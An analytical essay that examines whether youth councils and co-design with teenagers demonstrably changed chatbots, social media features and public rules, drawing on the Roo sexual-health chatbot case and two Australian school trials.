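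Chapman and Steinberg warn that many of the documents concern only the American market and may not describe Snap's current products. They also found internal messages suggesting that YouTube had never evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help users manage their time. California now requires similar reminders from companion chatbots. A youth council could give useful opinions about them, but those wouldn't replace an evaluation of whether the reminders help.

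The Hawai‘i Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025) makes a similar accusation against TikTok, alleging that the company strictly limits any change, including a safety change, that could reduce the time people spend on the app. If that is true, it restricts what a youth council can achieve. The complaint attributes compulsive use to the recommended feed, automatic playback, endless scrolling and notifications, and TikTok hasn't credited its council with a change to any of these. The Sleep Hours Mission is some evidence against the allegation because it rewards people for staying off the app, but only if they choose to take part.

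These are one side's allegations, and the state chose which sentences to quote from documents that readers can't see in full. The state alleges, citing an internal document, that almost 20% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and five in the morning. If TikTok has such figures, it could easily measure whether the Sleep Hours Mission reduces use at night.

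### Other reasons for a change

When a company makes its product safer for teenagers, its youth council is rarely the only possible cause. The two largest changes to chatbots for minors in 2025 had other obvious possible causes.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s that November. Bereaved parents had already sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's deaths. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to minors (Austria, *Teens are confiding in AI. Instead, they should help shape it*). California had enacted Senate Bill 243 in October.

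OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death by suicide.

The order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused either change. OpenAI could have been working on parental controls for some time, and it says individual experts helped it decide which to build first. But teenagers don't appear in the public account of either decision, and pressure from courts and regulators is enough to explain both.

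That pressure has since grown. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, and another in New Mexico found Meta liable for failing to protect children from predators. These verdicts give social media companies a strong financial reason to improve protection for teenagers, whatever their youth councils recommended.

Expert advice is another possible explanation for TikTok's changes. The Hawaiian complaint quotes a report on dangerous online challenges that TikTok commissioned in 2021 from Praesidio, the agency that now runs its youth council. According to the report, emotions are intense in early adolescence and judgement can lag behind them. So TikTok had professional advice on its youngest users' self-control two years before any council member could have raised the subject.

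Young people are more likely to have influenced the details of what a company does than its decision to act. A lawsuit may explain why OpenAI sends alerts to parents at all, and the experts the company consulted may explain why the alerts are worded as they are. The best place to look for young people's influence is therefore in details that no court, regulator or professional had requested. The Well-being tree is fairly good evidence by this test, since a judge would be very unlikely to order one, but it is a very small change.

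### Changes to public rules

Changes are easier to trace at public bodies than at companies, because public bodies usually publish a draft, invite comments and then publish the final text. The UK's data protection regulator had to consult children before it issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, which it published in draft in 2019 and in final form in 2020. Ofcom said in April 2025 that its researchers had heard from more than 27,000 children while it designed its codes on protecting them.

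A number like that is evidence that the consultation was large, but not that the children's comments changed any clause. To check, a researcher could compare the draft with the final code and look for the comments that preceded each change. Companies, charities and parents comment on the same drafts, so they may have asked for some of the same changes as children. The clearest evidence would be a change that only children had asked for, or one where the regulator cited them in its published reasons.

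Scotland may produce a rare record of young people's views changing a public rule about AI, if the Scottish Government's promised feedback on its school guidelines links particular views to particular passages. Children's Parliament reports that its Calls to Action have influenced policies, but this is unconfirmed because nobody has listed those policies.

The children's recommendations in *Me & AI* are public, but the link from them to the outcome of the UN Dialogue is weak.

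### Roo, a chatbot that teenagers changed

The best-documented case in AI is Roo, a chatbot that answers questions about sex and relationships for Planned Parenthood, a non-profit American provider of reproductive health care. Roo handled about 640,000 sessions in 2023. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (Liem, Casline and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers aged 15 to 18 reviewed it.

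The teenagers belonged to a standing council at Northwestern University and already knew one another from earlier projects. They tried Roo on their own and then discussed it for a week on a private Discord server, where the researchers had posted three open questions. Members could endorse one another's comments with emoji, which gave the researchers a rough measure of agreement. The researchers wrote summaries, let the members check them, and sent them to Planned Parenthood. Its staff then chose changes based on how often the teenagers had raised a point, how many had endorsed it, and how easily the organisation could act on it.

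Liem and colleagues set the criticisms beside the changes that Planned Parenthood made between May 2023 and October 2024:

| What the teenagers said | What Planned Parenthood did |
|---|---|
| Roo had too little on transgender health | Added 15 answers on subjects such as testosterone and chest binding |
| It lacked suggested questions on sexual assault, miscarriage and sex toys | Added entries on all three |
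| "Everybody is different" is a useless answer | Added statistics and examples |
| Some wording assumed that everyone is straight and cisgender | Rewrote prompts and answers in gender-neutral language |
| It was unclear whether Roo was a person, a script or an AI | Rewrote the introduction to explain this |
| It needed menus, a dark mode and a more advanced model | Shortened some conversations and left the rest for later |

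This change is documented, and the evidence is more persuasive because the table also includes requests that Planned Parenthood didn't grant. A company could publish a similar table after every council meeting.

Roo's design made the changes easier. It matches each question to an answer in a library written by Planned Parenthood's staff, so when they add an answer on chest binding, users who ask about it can get exactly that text. A language model such as ChatGPT composes its own replies, so staff could not guarantee that users would get their wording.

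Some early changes may have had another source, because Liem and colleagues don't date the week of discussion and they count changes from May 2023, when the university was still recruiting council members. Planned Parenthood's staff also helped to analyse the comments and write the article, so the organisation that made the changes was partly reporting on itself. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, repeats the finding but relies on the same article.

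Some advice also changed before it reached the product. One teenager said Roo should be able to answer a question however people phrase it, because a young girl will probably ask whether sex hurts "for girls" rather than use more careful wording. Four others endorsed this. The documented change rewrote Roo's own prompt about "people with vaginas", as other members had wanted. That doesn't conflict with the girl's need, but the article doesn't list any test of whether Roo still understood her wording.

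The members had conflicting views on statistics. The request for figures instead of vague reassurance drew seven endorsements, more than any other comment the article quotes. Another member objected to an answer that mentioned the age by which people have usually had sex, because it might pressure a 17-year-old who hadn't. Planned Parenthood tried to satisfy both by adding figures with more context. Nobody has reported asking users whether this worked.

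Nobody measured whether the teenagers' edits to Roo had any benefit. The researchers didn't collect conversations with Roo or compare users of the old and new versions. Roo was part of a larger randomised trial of an HIV prevention programme that texts teenagers, but that trial compares the whole programme with plain information, so it can't isolate the effect of the edits.

Changes can also be undone. Several members wanted a way to reach a person when Roo couldn't help. The public version already offered a live chat with health educators, which the researchers had removed from the version the teenagers tested. Planned Parenthood added more phrases that would lead users to the chat. Austria, a nurse researcher who is setting up a youth co-design project and so has an interest in the subject, reports that the organisation has since shut down the live chat indefinitely. Austria also asked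 Roo "How can I get my organ removed?" and got an answer about having one's tubes tied. The question is ambiguous and one exchange proves little, but a council that met again could have noticed both problems.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Strongest evidence so far | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Discord's council, OpenAI's teen council | None reported yet | A first account of their advice |
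| Google's youth panels | Consultation | The panels' findings |
| Meta's Los Angeles students | Consultation | A named change to teen accounts |
| UK children's codes | Consultation | A clause traced to children's comments |
| *Me & AI*, the Irish assembly and juries | Published advice | A government's reply to each recommendation |
| Snap's and Microsoft's councils | Published advice, in the company's summary | A named change |
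| TikTok's and Roblox's councils | Claimed influence | Dated proposals from members |
| Children's Parliament in Scotland | Claimed influence | A list of the policies that changed |
| Mia, the Australian mental health chatbot | Recorded change, with adults aged 18 to 30 | The same process with minors |
| Roo | Recorded change | A comparison of the old and new versions |

For both chatbots with recorded changes, researchers and the people who ran the chatbot had agreed, before the young participants gave any comments, that those comments would go into the next version.

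### What happens to co-designed health tools

Health researchers have worked with adolescents on apps and websites for longer than AI companies have, so their record gives some idea of what usually happens after young people give input. *The use of co-design with young people for digital mental health support* (McGovern, Glennon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 papers, which involved 1,180 people aged 25 or under.

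Most of the projects stopped well before anyone could benefit. Of the 30 whose outcomes McGovern and colleagues list, 14 ended with design requirements or recommendations and 13 with a prototype. The other three produced an online training programme, the content for an app, and a chatbot. These numbers partly reflect the review's focus on papers about the design process, and a team may have reported a finished product elsewhere. Still, a published account of a workshop is poor evidence that a product exists.

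The review also found no agreed definition of "co-design". Twelve papers didn't define their approach, and the others each used a different definition. One paper listed co-design as a keyword but described its work as "consultation activities". A claim that co-designed tools work better is hard to test when "co-design" can mean either a partnership of several months or one afternoon of comments.

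More encouragingly, Liem and colleagues cite a finding that young people's reported use of sexual health services more than doubled after they helped to produce an intervention. But judging by its title, the review they cite covers digital health interventions for LGBTIQ+ young people in general, not just those that young people helped to produce. The increase may be due more to having such a tool than to who designed it.

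Outside technology, the evidence about what happens to young people's advice is no better. Gebrekristos and colleagues asked members of African youth councils whether organisations followed up on their recommendations, but following up can mean anything from sending a letter to adopting a new policy.

### Two trials in Australian schools

A few tools designed with adolescents have reached randomised trials, which are the best way to measure a benefit. Austria cites one of these tools, Mind your Mate, as a sign that co-design is promising.

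Mind your Mate is a 40-minute online lesson and a smartphone app that teach teenagers to support friends who have problems with anxiety, depression, alcohol or drugs. Birrell, Furneaux-Bate and colleagues developed it with 23 adolescents, along with experts, school staff and software developers (*Development of a Peer Support Mobile App and Web-Based Lesson*, 2022). The adolescents contributed through a survey and two focus groups, which is closer to consultation than to full partnership.

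For the trial, Birrell, Debenham and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a Peer-Support Mobile App for Mental Health and Substance Use*, randomly assigned 12 schools in Sydney either to the programme or to their usual health lessons. They had calculated that they needed 720 students. They got 166, largely because parents didn't return consent forms during the pandemic. These were the average scores for symptoms of depression, where a higher score is worse:

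| Group | Start | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mind your Mate (88 students) | 9.33 | 8.33 |
| Usual lessons (78 students) | 6.47 | 7.61 |

The researchers estimated that the programme lowered scores by 1.86 points compared with usual lessons, or just under a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = −0.31). That would be a respectable result for a programme given to a whole class, but the 95% confidence interval (−3.73 to 0.02) just includes zero.

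There are several reasons to doubt that the programme did this. The two groups differed by almost three points before it began. People with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, so the groups would probably have moved towards each other anyway. After a year, the Mind your Mate students still had the worse average. The trial also found no clear effect on the seven outcomes other than depression, which included anxiety (*d* = −0.13), general distress, knowledge, drinking and seeking help from friends.

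The app itself probably deserves little credit. Only 43 of the 88 students registered on it, and they opened it 1.7 times on average. None of them used the feature for planning a conversation with a friend, although the programme was meant to help students support their friends. Austria writes that depression fell "among users", but the average covers everyone in the group, including the half who never signed up. If the programme did help, the lesson is the more likely cause. Although their peers had helped to design the app, students who hadn't downloaded it most often said that they lacked motivation or didn't think it useful.

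The Health4Life trial was much larger, following more than 6,600 students, aged 11 to 13 at the start, in 71 schools. The program consists of six online lessons built around cartoon stories, with an optional app, and covers alcohol, smoking, diet, exercise, sleep and screen time. *A Web-Based Intervention to Prevent Multiple Chronic Disease Risk Factors Among Adolescents* describes how the program's developers worked with students, teachers and health professionals.

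After two years the programme had changed none of the six behaviours. The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between the groups, was 0.79 for excessive screen time (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.06) and 1.24 for drinking (0.58 to 2.64). O'Dean, Smout and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescent behavioural intentions*, report that students knew more about healthy habits for up to two years. Straight after the lessons, students were also less inclined to try alcohol and tobacco and more inclined to sleep longer and cut their screen time. Only the effect on their intention to cut screen time lasted a year, and it had disappeared by two years.

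A tool can therefore be developed carefully with young people and still not change what they do. The result on intentions is perhaps the most useful one for a chatbot company. If teenagers try a new break reminder and say they intend to log off earlier, the company should later check whether they do.

### The comparison that would answer the question

Suppose that Mind your Mate had clearly worked. The trial still couldn't have shown that involving adolescents was the reason, because the other schools had no app. Its result combines two effects:

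co-designed tool compared with usual lessons = effect of a tool that adults designed alone + extra effect of involving young people

If the co-designed tool lowers depression scores by two points in a trial, the result doesn't show how much the adolescents' work contributed. A tool designed by adults alone might also have lowered scores by two points, in which case the adolescents' work added nothing. Or it might have lowered them by only half a point, in which case their work added one and a half points. The failure of Health4Life is just as ambiguous, since a version designed without students might have done worse.

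To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare a co-designed tool with one that adults made for the same purpose. For example, a chatbot company could give its current rule for replying to lonely teenagers to two teams of equally experienced staff, with the same budget and deadline. One team would revise the rule alone, and the other would revise it with a group of teenagers. Both versions would have to meet the same safety minimum. The company would then randomly assign teenage users to one version or the other, with suitable consent, and people who didn't know which version was which would assess the results.

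The outcome measured has to be something good for the teenager, such as whether they contacted a friend or relative in the following week. Time spent with the chatbot is unsuitable, because a version that encouraged dependence would score best.

A trial to measure the extra effect of co-design would need many participants, because that effect is probably smaller than the effect of having a tool at all. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Birrell and colleagues wanted 720 students to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so they would have needed about 2,880 to detect one of 0.1. Few school trials can recruit that many, but a company with millions of teenage users could do so in days.

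Even then, one trial would compare only two rules, and the result might reflect how perceptive the teenagers or the other team happened to be. Finding out whether involving young people generally improves rules would take several such comparisons, on different subjects and with different teenagers.

Planned Parenthood could have learned something from a simpler test by showing half of Roo's users the old version and half the new one for a month, and asking whether they had found what they needed. Withholding the new answers on sexual assault for an experiment would have been wrong, but the gender-neutral wording and the new introduction would have been fair to test.
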